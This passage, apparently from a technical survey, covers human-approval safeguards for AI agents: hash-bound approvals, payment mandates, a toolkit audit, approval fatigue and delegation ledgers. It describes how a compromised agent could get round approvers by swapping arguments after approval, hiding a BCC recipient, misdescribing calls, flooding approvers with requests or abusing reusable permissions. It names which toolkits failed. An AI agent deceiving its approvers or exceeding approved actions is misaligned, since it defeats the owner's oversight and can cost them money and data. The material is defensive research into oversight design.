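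The step-up gateway runs on a separate machine from the agent and keeps the credentials. The agent holds only a token for its session with the gateway. If the joinery used this gateway, the timber invoice would go through the following steps.

1. The agent asks the gateway to run `make_payment(account="0071", amount=4200)`. It can add an explanation, which never becomes part of the description of the payment.
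2. The gateway converts the call into a standard description, $\Delta$, and checks it against written rules that allow it, deny it or require approval. This payment requires approval.
3. The gateway stores $\Delta$, computes its hash $h$, and gives the agent nothing but an identifier.
4. The owner opens an approval page on the phone, which the gateway has written from $\Delta$. If the owner agrees, the phone's passkey signs a challenge that contains $h$.
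5. The gateway checks the signature with the owner's public key and keeps it as a receipt.
6. The agent returns with the identifier. The gateway marks the approval as used, in one indivisible step, and makes the payment in the stored description.

A simplified description might look like this:

```
{
  "agent": "joinery-agent",
  "args": {"account": "0071", "amount": "4200.00 EUR"},
  "class": "pay",
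  "expires": "2026-12-04T10:05:00Z",
  "targets": ["0071"],
  "tool": "make_payment"
}
```

The gateway computes

$$h = H(\text{JCS}(\Delta)), \qquad c = H(\text{JCS}(\{\text{tag}, h, \text{id}, n, g\})),$$

where JCS is a standard way of writing structured data and $c$ is the challenge. The tag states what kind of message this is, $\text{id}$ is the identifier and $n$ is a number the gateway uses only once. The last item, $g$, is the hash of any standing permission that the owner gives at the same time, and is empty here.

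Suppose the agent reads the forged email while the owner is looking at the phone, then returns with the right identifier and the forger's account number. The new arguments have a different hash, so the gateway reports a mismatch and pays nobody. The agent can submit the forger's account as a new request, but the owner will get a new page showing that account. If the agent returns with only the identifier, the gateway pays account 0071, because it runs its own stored copy of the call. If the agent tries the identifier again later, the approval is gone.

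The gateway therefore makes at most one payment per approval, and it may make none. If the connection to the bank fails just after the gateway marks the approval as used, somebody has to find out whether the order got through before the owner approves the payment again.

In Kodathala and colleagues' scripted tests, an agent could always swap a call's arguments after approval if the approval was tied only to a run or session, but the gateway blocked every attempt. The results were the same when the agent reused an old approval. The gateway's perfect score follows from its design. The delay is small, at about 3.5 milliseconds to process a call that needs approval and 3.4 milliseconds to verify the passkey's signature, excluding network time and the owner's response time.

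### Why the description needs a canonical form

A hash depends on the exact text of a description, so two programs that describe the same payment get different hashes if one writes the account before the amount and the other writes the amount first. The gateway therefore has to write every description in one agreed way, called its canonical form. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS) specifies the field order, spacing and number format.

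If two descriptions of the same payment have different hashes, the owner may have to approve it twice. If two different payments have the same hash, an approval for one also unlocks the other, which is much worse. Let $\text{Canon}(q)$ be the canonical description of a tool call $q$, and $E(q)$ the effect of running it. Safety requires that, for any two calls,

$$\text{Canon}(q) = \text{Canon}(q') \;\Longrightarrow\; E(q) = E(q').$$

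JCS can't ensure this, because it only standardizes how a description is written. Whoever designs the description has to include every detail that matters. The gateway has a closed list of arguments for each tool and refuses any call with an argument not on the list. Under this rule, the BCC field that sent Bob the summary would either have appeared in the description or blocked the email. A call can also contain only one amount and one currency, so every part of the system uses the same number as the price.

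The designer must also decide which differences don't matter. The gateway turns relative file names into absolute ones, so that two names for the same file give the same description, and it puts email addresses in lower case. Lowercasing assumes that no mail server delivers `Anna@` and `anna@` to different people. That is nearly always true, but a wrong assumption of this kind would let an approval cover an operation the owner never saw.

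Labelling the fields in the challenge also prevents ambiguity. If the gateway simply joined the parts together, identifier 7 followed by number 10 would look the same as identifier 71 followed by number 0.

### What the proofs cover

Kodathala and colleagues checked 53 statements, or lemmas, with Tamarin, and each gave the result they expected. Not all 53 are guarantees. Some check that an honest approval can succeed, since a gateway that refused everything would pass every other test. Others are false statements about weakened designs, for which Tamarin found the expected attacks.

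In the model, the agent is an attacker who chooses every tool call and every explanation and can open any number of sessions. The main guarantee is that an operation runs under an approval only if the human approved that operation beforehand. This guarantee depends on three assumptions, and removing any one of them makes an attack possible.

| Assumption removed | The attack that Tamarin found | What still holds |
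|---|---|---|
| The human decides from the page's trusted fields, not from the agent's explanation | The agent describes a payment of 500 to an attacker as "send 5 to alice", and the human agrees | The signature covers the real payment |
| Enrolment is closed, so only the owner of the device can register the first passkey | The agent registers its own passkey and approves its own calls | Each approval works only once |
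| The page is honest and displays the operation that it asks the device to sign | The page displays one operation and obtains a signature for another | The signature proves what the device signed, but not what the human saw |

The weakened designs help show what each part of the gateway contributes. An approval that isn't bound to an operation can still be limited to one use, but the agent chooses what to use it for. A version that never marks approvals as used loses only the single-use guarantee. Replacing the passkey with a secret shared by the phone and the gateway removes only the ability to prove to an outsider who approved, because the gateway could have produced the same proof itself.

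These proofs cover a model of the protocol, not the gateway's roughly 5,600 lines of Python, which the researchers checked with ordinary tests. In the model, the researchers also assume that two different descriptions never have the same hash.

### Microsoft's design

The gateway's designers acknowledge that its components are not new. SUDP, for example, also ties a passkey's signature to one operation. A similar scheme appears in ADR 0030, a design document that Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit project accepted in June 2026. According to Kodathala and colleagues, the scheme hashes the complete action with the same JSON standard, uses each approval once, refuses the action if anything fails to match, and keeps a log in which each entry includes a hash of the previous one. Under the scheme, a language model's opinion can't replace a human approval.

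Kodathala and colleagues found this design the strongest of the outside designs they tested, and none of their substitutions got past it. They also found that it writes decimal numbers as Python does instead of as the standard specifies, so a checker written in another language would compute a different hash for three of five sample numbers. This mismatch only causes needless refusals.

ADR 0030 leaves the approval screen and the channel to the developer and doesn't include a user signature. If the joinery adopted it, the agent couldn't change a payment after approval, but somebody would still have to check that the approval came from the owner.

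### Payment mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in 2025, extends the idea of dynamic linking to shopping agents. Suppose the joinery's agent orders oak from an online timber merchant while the owner is available to approve the order. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the merchant first signs the checkout, which is the final order with its prices. The agent then prepares two documents called mandates, each containing a hash of the checkout. The checkout mandate, for the merchant, authorizes the purchase of these goods, and the payment mandate authorizes the payment companies to pay for this order.

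The owner reads and signs both on a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary code without a language model. The merchant then compares the hash in its mandate with the checkout it signed. If the agent has changed the order or attached the payment to another one, the hashes don't match and the purchase fails.

The step-up gateway takes the description of the operation from the agent's tool call. AP2 takes it from the merchant, so the agent can't leave out a delivery charge and the merchant can't later deny the price. This works well for shopping because the merchant has a reason to state the terms precisely, but there is no such second party when an agent deletes files on the firm's own machine.

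Both mandates also result in signed receipts. If the joinery disputes the order, an investigator can recompute the checkout's hash and check whether the mandates and receipts all refer to it. This can show what the owner signed, but not whether the owner read it.

The owner won't always be available to approve an order, so AP2 has open mandates, which set the owner's conditions before any order exists, as well as closed mandates, which cover one final order. An open mandate might allow up to 4,500 euros of oak from either of two merchants. It also includes the agent's public key. Once the agent finds a suitable order, the agent signs the closed mandate itself, and the merchant and the payment companies check the order against the owner's conditions.

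An open mandate binds the owner's approval to a set of orders, so it is closer to a limited grant than to an approval of one operation. To prevent an agent from using one open mandate for several orders, AP2 forbids the agent to present the mandate again unless its previous order was rejected. But a compromised agent could ignore this rule, so the rule protects the owner only if the merchants or payment companies keep their own record of which mandates an agent has already used.

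Kodathala and colleagues attacked AP2's reference software and couldn't change anything the user had signed, but they had more success with its sample approval screen. The screen shows the payee's name, which the merchant chooses, while the signature covers the payee's identifier. Two different payees can therefore look the same to the person approving.

### Consent integrity

Coding agents mostly act through commands, whose effects are harder to describe than a payment. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, defines a property for them called consent integrity, which has four conditions:

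- A trusted program writes the approval text from the real action and not from the agent's account of it.
- The text includes every fact that matters for security, such as whether the command sends data out or deletes something permanently.
- The user reads it and answers over a channel that the agent can neither draw on nor answer.
- No action runs except the one the user approved.

Weng's prototype meets the last condition by comparing hashes of canonical actions, and it refused all three swapped commands in a small test. It assumes that the separate channel exists and that every action passes through the program.

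Writing a complete description is the hardest part. A hash of `python3 deploy.py` covers the script's name but not what the script does. The prototype reads such scripts and undoes common ways of disguising commands. If it still can't determine what a command does, it marks the command "uninspectable" and asks the user. Weng therefore promises less than the ideal. The program may fail to explain an action, but it should never present a dangerous one as safe.

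The prototype falls short even of this. On a public catalogue of 1,330 ways to misuse standard Unix tools, it let 10.0 per cent through without asking, all of which used tools on its list of trusted programs. On another catalogue, of 28,798 ordinary commands, it marked 87.0 per cent as uninspectable, usually because the tool wasn't on the list. A longer list would produce fewer questions but more misses, and Weng sees no way around this for a program that only inspects commands before they run. The 87 per cent figure probably overstates the problem for a typical user, since the catalogue contains thousands of tools that most people rarely use.

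| | What the approval covers | User's signature | Channel for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-up gateway | The complete tool call | Yes | The owner's phone |
| ADR 0030 | The complete action | No | Left to the developer |
| AP2, user present | The order that the merchant signed | Yes | A screen without a language model |
| Consent integrity | The command as the trusted program observes it | No | Assumed |

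None of these designs checks where the agent got the details. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) combines exact authorization and single use with a check on the evidence for protected fields, such as the account number in a payment.

### An audit of ten toolkits

Most developers use their toolkit's approval feature, which pauses the agent and waits for an answer, instead of building a gateway. Kodathala and colleagues tested nine such toolkits and read the code of a tenth, OpenClaw. They replaced the language model with a fixed script so that the model's choices wouldn't affect the results.

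To measure binding, the researchers asked whether anyone could change the arguments between the approval and the action. A toolkit passed if neither a program that could resume the paused run nor one that could edit the stored data could change the arguments. It got a partial pass if only someone who could edit the stored data could change them. Deliberate corrections by the approver didn't count as failures. The audit covered twelve rows, since two toolkits had two relevant features each, and the researchers could measure binding in eight of them.

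| Toolkit and version | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.23.1 | Pass | It rejects a resumed run if the arguments differ |
| AutoGen 0.7.5, code approval | Pass | It runs exactly the code that the user approved |
| MCP Python SDK 2.3.0 | Pass | The arguments stay on the server |
| Google ADK 2.12.0 | Partial | It rejected all five mismatched confirmations but trusts its stored data |
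| LangGraph 1.2.15 | Fail | It runs whatever arguments are in the saved state |
| Agno 3.1.3 | Fail | It runs whatever arguments are in the saved state |
| Pydantic AI 2.56.0 | Fail | It takes the arguments from a message history that the caller supplies |
| CrewAI 1.15.27, tool-call hook | Fail, low severity | Later code can change arguments after an earlier check approved them |

A pass here means only that the arguments stay the same. The software for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, passed. But in another test, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical approval requests, so an approver who said "yes" could not have been deciding on either payment in particular.

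In five of the rows, an approval normally worked only once, but it worked again if somebody restored the run to an earlier state. The approval had no one-time number or expiry time of its own, so restoring the run erased the toolkit's only record that the approval had been used.

The researchers concluded from the programming interfaces that no toolkit produces an approval record that an outsider can verify. The toolkits typically store an approval as an unsigned flag. If the joinery and its bank disagreed about a payment, the flag would prove little, because anyone with access to the database could have set it. IETF's *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a draft proposal, describes a signed receipt that ties an approver's key to one exact action. A third party can check the receipt offline.

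The finding about records is one of 32 entries in the audit that are judgements, all of which the researchers left out of their counts. The results also cover only each toolkit's documented approval feature. A team could fix several of the problems by giving every approval a one-time number and letting only a trusted service resume a paused run. LangGraph's failure is serious if the agent can write to the saved state, but matters much less if that state is on a server the agent can't reach.

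Results like these also go out of date. An earlier study had reported that Agno allowed substitution up to version 3.0.9. Kodathala and colleagues ran the same test on 3.0.9, 3.0.10 and 3.1.3, the newest release they measured, and substitution still worked on all three. Version 3.1.3 did block simple reuse of an approval, but restoring an earlier state got around the block. The researchers hadn't contacted the maintainers of any toolkit, so the developers may not have known about the other problems. Anyone who depends on one of these features can run the public test programs on their installed version.

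### When the approved call does something else

The audit left out commercial coding agents. In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) tested one, Claude Code, running each scenario 19 or 20 times. In one scenario, a developer approves a command that records changes to a project. As is common, the project has a script that runs automatically before each such command and adds every other changed file. In 45 per cent of the runs, the approved command also recorded a private edit that the developer hadn't meant to include. There was no attacker, and the agent ran the command exactly as approved.

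Wang then designed a token that ties an approval to the user, agent, session, tool, arguments, scope and expiry time. When Wang replayed the recorded runs with this token, it blocked every use of an approval by the wrong agent or in the wrong session. But it made a difference in only one of the 20 runs with the automatic script, because all the fields matched in the other 19.

An operation's effect depends on the call $c$ and on the state of the system, $\sigma$, which includes files, settings and scripts like this one. An approval that covers only the call leaves open the possibility that

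$$E(c, \sigma_{\text{approval}}) \neq E(c, \sigma_{\text{execution}}).$$

In Wang's scenario the state didn't even have to change, because the developer hadn't thought about the script. It's debatable whether that counts as a failure of the approval, since the script belongs to the project and the developer could have read it. Wang acknowledges that the study applies a stated policy about what each approval covers, and that the 45 per cent figure doesn't predict how often this happens in ordinary projects.

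The problem is clearer when state changes between approval and execution. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* uses the term "stale consent" for approvals that no longer match the call's effect because, for instance, a search now returns different records or a name points to a different file. Suppose the joinery's owner approves "pay all invoices due this week" when there are three of them. If a forged fourth invoice arrives before the agent runs the call, the same call will also pay the forger.

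The proposed remedy is to work out the effect in a trial run before asking the owner for approval. The owner would then approve a list of three payments, and a fourth would need a new decision. This works when a program can predict the effect, but it is less useful when another company's server determines it, as when an email goes to a mailing list whose members only that server knows. Tying the approval to too much of the state can also make it invalid too easily. If the owner buys timber in a foreign currency and the approval fixes the price to the cent, a change in the exchange rate may invalidate it a minute later. An upper limit on the price would be more practical, even though it allows more than one outcome.

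Actions that the owner approves one by one can also combine to produce a result the owner has forbidden. Suppose the owner has said that the customer list must not leave the firm. The agent asks to copy the list to a shared folder, and later asks to give the timber merchant access to that folder. The owner approves both requests, each action runs exactly as approved, and the merchant has the list. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a ledger that uses trusted records of where data came from to present the next action together with its consequence. The owner could then see, when the second request arrived, that the folder contained the customer list.

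## What the approver sees and how often they are asked

A signed approval proves which operation was approved on the owner's phone, but not that the owner understood the operation or even looked at it. Whether they did depends on who wrote the text on the screen and how many similar requests the owner had already handled that day.

### One email, two screens

Suppose a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. A compromised agent prepares the email, blind-copies an attacker's address and requests approval. Kodathala and colleagues compare two screens the approver might see.

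The first screen shows the agent's own description, which gives the file, the boss's address and the subject line. The description is accurate but omits the second recipient. The other screen shows a trusted card, built by trusted code from the operation itself. Its title lists both addresses, a warning line shows that there are two recipients, and the agent's description appears at the bottom in a box marked as untrusted.

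Fifteen language models acted as approvers and saw both screens. All 15 approved the email when they saw the description and refused it when they saw the card. One model accepted the description as an exact match for the user's request, then refused the email shown on the card because the user had never asked for the extra recipient.

Effect binding wouldn't have helped with the first screen. It ensures that the executed call matches the one the phone signed, and that call included the hidden recipient, so the attacker would still have received a copy.

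### What a trusted card has to show

An agent that can't write the card can still choose the values that appear on it, and some values are confusing. The step-up gateway therefore puts values in quotation marks and states their types. It prints invisible characters as visible codes and shortens very long values, with a warning. Names that the agent chose for its arguments appear in a separate section so that they can't be mistaken for the card's own labels. The title lists every recipient, account, web address and file that the call affects, and the card marks any recipient the agent hasn't used before.

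The designers wanted different operations always to produce different cards. If $\text{Card}(\Delta)$ is the card for the description $\Delta$, then

$$\text{Card}(\Delta) = \text{Card}(\Delta') \;\Longrightarrow\; \Delta = \Delta'.$$

This rules out the failure in the Model Context Protocol software, where payments of 10 and 10,000 produced the same request. But an approver may still miss the difference between two cards if the forger's account number differs from the timber merchant's by only two digits.

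A card can also be accurate and still tell the approver very little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

Leaving details out can also let attacks through. When Kodathala and colleagues reduced the card to the payee and the amount, as some banking apps do, attacks succeeded 20 per cent of the time against a simulated approver, compared with 6 per cent for the full card. Many of the attacks were emails, and the short card omitted the subject, the body and any extra recipients. But in the user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed small but important errors when they had to find them in a detailed list of an agent's steps.

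### Testing the card on simulated approvers

The approvers in Kodathala and colleagues' experiments were language models or simple programs with assumed habits, not people. The results therefore show what an approver could catch from each screen, but they don't measure how often people would catch it.

One experiment used the same 609 AgentDojo pairs as the separate-phone test. The researchers replayed the benchmark's own tool calls and inserted the attacker's calls before the last important step of the user's task. The agent falsely described each inserted call as the step the user was expecting.

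| Simulated approver | Attacks that succeeded with the agent's description only | With a trusted card that includes the description | With a trusted card alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the card with the task | 54% | 3% | 3% |
| Believes the agent's words whenever they appear | 54% | 54% | 5% |

The approver in the first row is better than any person could be, because it compares the whole card with the card the correct call would have produced. The attacks that still succeeded were actions the gateway's rules allowed without asking anyone, such as fetching a web page. The 609 pairs contain only 26 different attacks, so the figures are less precise than they look, and the 95 per cent interval for the 3 per cent figure runs from 0 to 11 per cent.

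In the second row, the card had an effect only after the researchers removed the agent's description from it. An "untrusted" label doesn't protect an approver who reads only the reassuring sentence under it. The gateway hides the description until the approver opens it. This is a reasonable compromise because an owner may want to read the agent's explanation of why a payment is due, but leaving the description out is safer.

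### Fifteen models as approvers

Companies already use models to approve agents' actions, so Kodathala and colleagues tested the two screens on 15 models from nine vendors. They wrote 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that looked slightly unusual, such as a large payment that the user had asked for. Each model judged every request four times under each of three conditions: the description alone, the card with the description, and the card without it. This gave 6,120 decisions in total.

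The models caught 30 per cent of the attacks when shown only the descriptions and 98 per cent when shown the cards with descriptions. Every model improved, with individual rates rising from a range of 13 to 52 per cent to a range of 90 to 100 per cent.

The size of the improvement depended on the kind of attack. The models always caught an extra recipient from the card but never from the description, which contained no sign of it. They caught look-alike web addresses 96 per cent of the time even without the card, because the agent's description repeated the suspicious address. With the card, they did worst on attacks that replaced one value with a plausible alternative, such as an account number with two digits swapped, and caught 88 per cent of them. This kind of attack is the most worrying for the joinery, and checking the account against the supplier register would be more reliable than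 relying on an approver to spot the change.

The card also led the models to refuse 16 per cent of harmless requests (103 in all), whereas they refused none from the description. A flaw in the test caused 88 of these refusals. The researchers had filled message bodies with text such as "report placeholder" to avoid using real documents. The card displayed this text, and the models objected that the agent was sending a placeholder instead of the report. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2 per cent. The flaw can't explain the high catch rate, which would still be 92 per cent if every refused attack whose reason mentioned a placeholder counted as missed.

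When these models could also see the card, removing the agent's description changed at most 2 of 34 decisions for any model. The program in the AgentDojo test, by contrast, relied on the agent's description. Unlike a model, though, a person may read the fortieth card less thoroughly than the first.

### How people answer requests

Anthropic calls it "approval fatigue" when people who face many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) notes that a single coding task can produce dozens of requests, one for each file change, command and call to an outside service.

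Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic. A careful user would have the same approval rate if 97 per cent of the requests were harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. They reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents, so they don't approve everything, but they may reject a plan for many reasons unrelated to safety.

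Better evidence comes from Anthropic's study of hired testers, most of whom approved a planted dangerous command. About 17 per cent of those who met the command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5 per cent of those who had already answered 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have clicked through requests faster from the start. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was replacing these requests with its own model approver. Even so, fatigue was only part of the problem, because most testers who met the command early still approved it.

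Independent surveys also find a lot of inattention, although they rely on self-reports. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about how they handle permission requests. Of these, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skim them, and 20.6 per cent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. However, 76.6 per cent said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

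Developers who review code carefully don't seem to be much more careful with approvals. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64 per cent said they often approve at least one kind of action without close review. Among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, the figure was 61 per cent, not significantly lower than the 67 per cent among the others. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70 per cent, against 43 per cent of those who knew of none). This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavier use could lead to both.

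Developers who inspect the line-by-line changes in an agent's code were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action without careful checking, including access to secrets and destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that this habit gives them something concrete to check before they approve. That would favour trusted cards, but the survey can't show whether the habit or the carefulness came first.

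Many people respond to frequent requests by turning them off. By June 2026, half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules were almost unlimited, such as those allowing any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off. In 80 of the 290 file incidents, the agent had acted under automatic approval, which some users had enabled to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

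### When extra requests reduce safety

If attention runs out, asking about every action could be less safe than asking about some. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, builds a simple model of this. A reviewer who has already handled $\ell$ requests catches a dangerous one with probability

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0, \ell - C)\bigr),$$

where $C$ is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. With $C = 25$, a reviewer catches everything up to the 25th request. After 44 requests, the chance of catching a dangerous one has fallen to 62 per cent.

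Turan applied this model to 125 agent actions, with a language model scoring the risk of the less clear-cut ones. The share of dangerous actions that got through fell from 57 per cent when the reviewer saw every action to 42 per cent when the reviewer saw only the riskiest 64 per cent. The share rose again when the reviewer saw even fewer, because the system itself then allowed too many dangerous actions.

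Turan says that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and isn't a finding about people. The best rate of 64 per cent is also a poor guide to ordinary work, because two thirds of the test actions were ones that a person should have approved or blocked. The model does show that an unnecessary request can do harm beyond taking a few seconds to answer.

An attacker could exploit this by having an agent make many harmless requests before a harmful one. In Turan's simulation, a system that passed 88 per cent of routine actions to the reviewer approved the harmful request about 40 per cent of the time after 50 routine actions. A system that passed on 26 per cent resisted the attack until the attacker had added about 100 routine actions, so the attacker could still succeed by adding more.

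Kodathala and colleagues simulated a more direct version, in which a compromised agent made up to 30 different harmful requests in one session. Their approver read the most important fields on the card but sometimes missed a difference. With no limits on requests, at least one attack succeeded in every session. The gateway's limits allow one waiting request and six calls a minute per session, merge identical requests, and lock the agent out after three refusals. With these limits on, attacks still succeeded in 45 to 60 per cent of sessions.

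As with auto mode, the risk adds up over even a few attempts. The researchers assumed that an approver would wrongly accept 20 per cent of harmful requests involving a small change to an email address. At that rate, an agent that can continue until its third refusal gets at least one harmful request through about 49 per cent of the time, and an agent with 30 attempts does so more than 99 per cent of the time. A cap on attempts doesn't make the approver better at judging each request. To keep the chance of a harmful request getting through in three attempts below 10 per cent, the approver could wrongly accept no more than about 3.4 per cent of them.

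Caps are still worth having because they are easy to add and common toolkits lack them. Kodathala and colleagues were able to check seven toolkits for a limit and found none. In five of them, a single turn by the model produced 20 waiting approvals.

The design of the request can also prevent some accidental approvals. Cloudscape's *User authorized actions* (2025), part of Amazon Web Services' guidance for interface designers, advises against preselecting the "approve" button for risky operations, because a stray press of Enter could confirm one. It also recommends that unanswered requests expire and that the agent then report that nothing ran.

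### Asking only about what matters

A system can ask for approval less often by setting a risk threshold. The joinery's owner, for example, might be asked to approve only payments that are large or go to a new account. Kodathala and colleagues tested several such policies on AgentDojo, with a simulated approver who became more likely to say yes after each request.

| When the gateway asks | Sessions in which an attack succeeded |
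|---|---|
| Never | 62% |
| About everything | 35% |
| Only about amounts and new payees | 31% |

The third policy looks best, and the approver made far fewer mistakes under it, but 25 of its 31 percentage points came from actions that no longer needed approval. A threshold helps only if harmful actions still require approval. The order of the policies also changed with the assumed rate of fatigue, so the gap between 31 and 35 per cent is too small to justify choosing one policy over another.

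Setting the threshold is partly a matter of judgement. Turan had a language model play three kinds of reviewer, and they agreed only moderately about which actions were risky. The cautious reviewer rated 45 of the 125 actions safe, while the pragmatic one rated 87 safe. Real reviewers may agree more or less than this, but the threshold has to be chosen by someone with the authority to do so, not by the agent.

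### Grouping related operations

The owner could see one card listing 12 payments instead of answering 12 separate requests on a Friday afternoon. Grouping them keeps effect binding intact if the signature covers the whole list. Cloudscape's more cautious pattern for bulk requests shows one tool at a time and lets the user approve or skip each, so the user is interrupted less often but makes just as many decisions.

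The high rejection rate for Claude's plans suggests that people may pay more attention when they review a whole task than when they review its individual steps. But the agent writes the plan, so approving it is like approving an email after reading only the agent's description of it. A safer request for approval of several actions would list the exact operations and put unusual ones in separate requests, since a forged invoice is easier to miss as the ninth line of 12 than on its own.

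Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred to confirm at points during a task instead of once at the end. If the joinery's agent saved all its questions for the end, the owner would have to fix any work that had already gone wrong.

### Approvals that cover later requests

Many products offer an "always allow" button, which Wang and colleagues criticize for expanding an agent's permissions without the user noticing. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who approves a file search for pricing data in a sales folder. If the user clicks "always allow", the agent can later search the whole home directory, because the permission covers the search tool and isn't limited to the folder. Of the study's 16 participants, 13 said they used "always allow" just to stop the requests.

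Their system, ConLeash, offers approvals with limits. It summarizes each tool call as

$$\varphi = \langle l_i, l_o, \tau, E \rangle,$$

where $l_i$ is where the data comes from, $l_o$ is where it goes, $\tau$ is how sensitive it is, and $E$ is what the call does, such as reading or deleting. When a user approves "searches in the sales folder", ConLeash stores the corresponding boundary $\varphi'$. A later call runs without a request if it lies inside that boundary ($\varphi \sqsubseteq \varphi'$). Otherwise the user gets a new request, which might offer to widen the boundary.

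In the user study, participants chose a reusable approval in 46.3 per cent of decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3 per cent when the only reusable option covered the whole tool. ConLeash then allowed 41.9 per cent of calls without asking. Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real working sessions from six developers, which included 291 calls that went beyond what the user had approved. Tool-wide permission caught none of these, Claude Code's auto mode caught 6, and ConLeash caught 278.

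That comparison favours ConLeash because the researchers counted the 291 crossings using their own definition of a boundary. Auto mode screens for dangerous actions, and many of the crossings may have been harmless. ConLeash also relies on a language model to work out each $\varphi$, and a mistake can wrongly let a call through or cause an unnecessary request. The study does show that people will accept a narrower permission if the interface offers one when they need it.

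People seem less willing to set limits beforehand. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of travel and email. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. One group decided on every action, and a second only on actions that a model had flagged. The third group started by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

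| Who decided | Requests per person | Excess actions blocked | Requests for excess actions that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, every time | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| A model first, then the participant | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| The participant's rules, then the participant | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

Participants in the third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of their decisions. They then approved excess actions more often than the other groups, even though they received fewer requests than people who decided every time. Fatigue can't explain this, and Yan doesn't claim to know what does. Perhaps setting the rules made participants feel that the main safeguard was already in place.

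The results need careful reading because Yan recruited part of the third group later, without random assignment, and nobody's real money or messages were at stake. Some of the approvals were also reasonable. Most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which went beyond the task but which they were entitled to approve. The choices about private information are harder to defend. The task never required any, so participants could have chosen "never" without hindering it, but only 10 of 35 did.

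Yan suggests that software could learn from repeated answers and propose a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one familiar recipient. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness instead of a settled preference. Software can address both points by proposing the rule on its own card and waiting for separate approval. However, a person who approved 20 messages without reading them may also approve the rule without reading it, and that mistake would affect every later message the rule covers.

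### The "allow similar" option

The step-up gateway offers reusable approval through a box marked "allow similar" on the trusted card. The gateway builds the permission from the operation on the card, and the phone signs both together. The amount can vary up to a cap and free text up to a set length, but recipients, accounts, files and web addresses stay fixed. The permission covers one tool in one session and has an expiry time and a maximum number of uses.

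This option accounted for the only differences in Kodathala and colleagues' test of the separate phone. The agent first got permission to send routine status emails, then tried to write to a new recipient.

| Simulated approver | Attacks that succeeded without "allow similar" | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive, but sometimes misses a changed recipient | 20% | 0% |
| Careless, and approves 30 per cent of cards unread | 30% | 70% |

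Without the option, the email to the new recipient arrived as one more card to approve, and the attentive approver sometimes missed the change. With the option, the gateway checked the recipient against the signed permission and caught the change every time. But when the careless approver granted a permission without reading it, that approval also covered later uses. Each percentage comes from only 20 trials, so the exact figures are rough, but the design explains why the results changed for both approvers.

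Whether the joinery should offer the option therefore depends on which approver its owner resembles, and the owner may not be a good judge of that. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a test that plants known errors in an agent's output to see whether the person overseeing it catches them. At the joinery, the gateway could occasionally ask the owner to approve a payment to a made-up account, then cancel it whatever the answer. If the owner approved two or three of these, the gateway could withdraw the "allow similar" box and go back to asking about each payment. The planted requests would add to the owner's load, so they would have to be rare.

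## Delegation, shared limits, expiry and withdrawal

When the gateway withdraws a standing permission, the agent may already have prepared a payment under it. Checking the agent's credential won't show whether that payment is still permitted, because the withdrawal doesn't change the credential. Zhou and Zhang give three reasons why an action may no longer be allowed even though its credential is still genuine and unexpired: another agent has used up the limit, an earlier attempt has already completed the task, or the principal has withdrawn the grant.

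### One item, two agents

In their example, an agent has permission to buy one item. It delegates the job to two purchasing agents and allows each to buy one. Both do so, and the principal ends up with two items, although neither purchasing agent exceeded its own limit. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the numbers they buy,

$$x_1 \le 1 \;\text{ and }\; x_2 \le 1 \quad \not\Longrightarrow \quad x_1 + x_2 \le 1.$$

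The first agent could have divided the limit between them, which works for money but not for a single item. Even with money, one agent may run out while the other has some left over.

A single agent can make the same mistake. If it places an order, gets no reply in time and orders again, the shop may fulfil both orders.

The repair is a shared record, or ledger, that the agents can't alter.

1. Agent A asks to buy the item. In one indivisible step, the ledger checks that one remains and reserves it for A. If these were separate steps, both agents could see "one left" before either reserved it.
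2. Agent B asks, and the ledger refuses because nothing remains.
3. A sends the order with an identifier that stays the same on every attempt. If A has to retry, a shop that supports duplicate detection recognizes the identifier and doesn't sell a second item.
4. The ledger records which version of the grant authorized the order, and checks before any retry whether the principal has withdrawn it.
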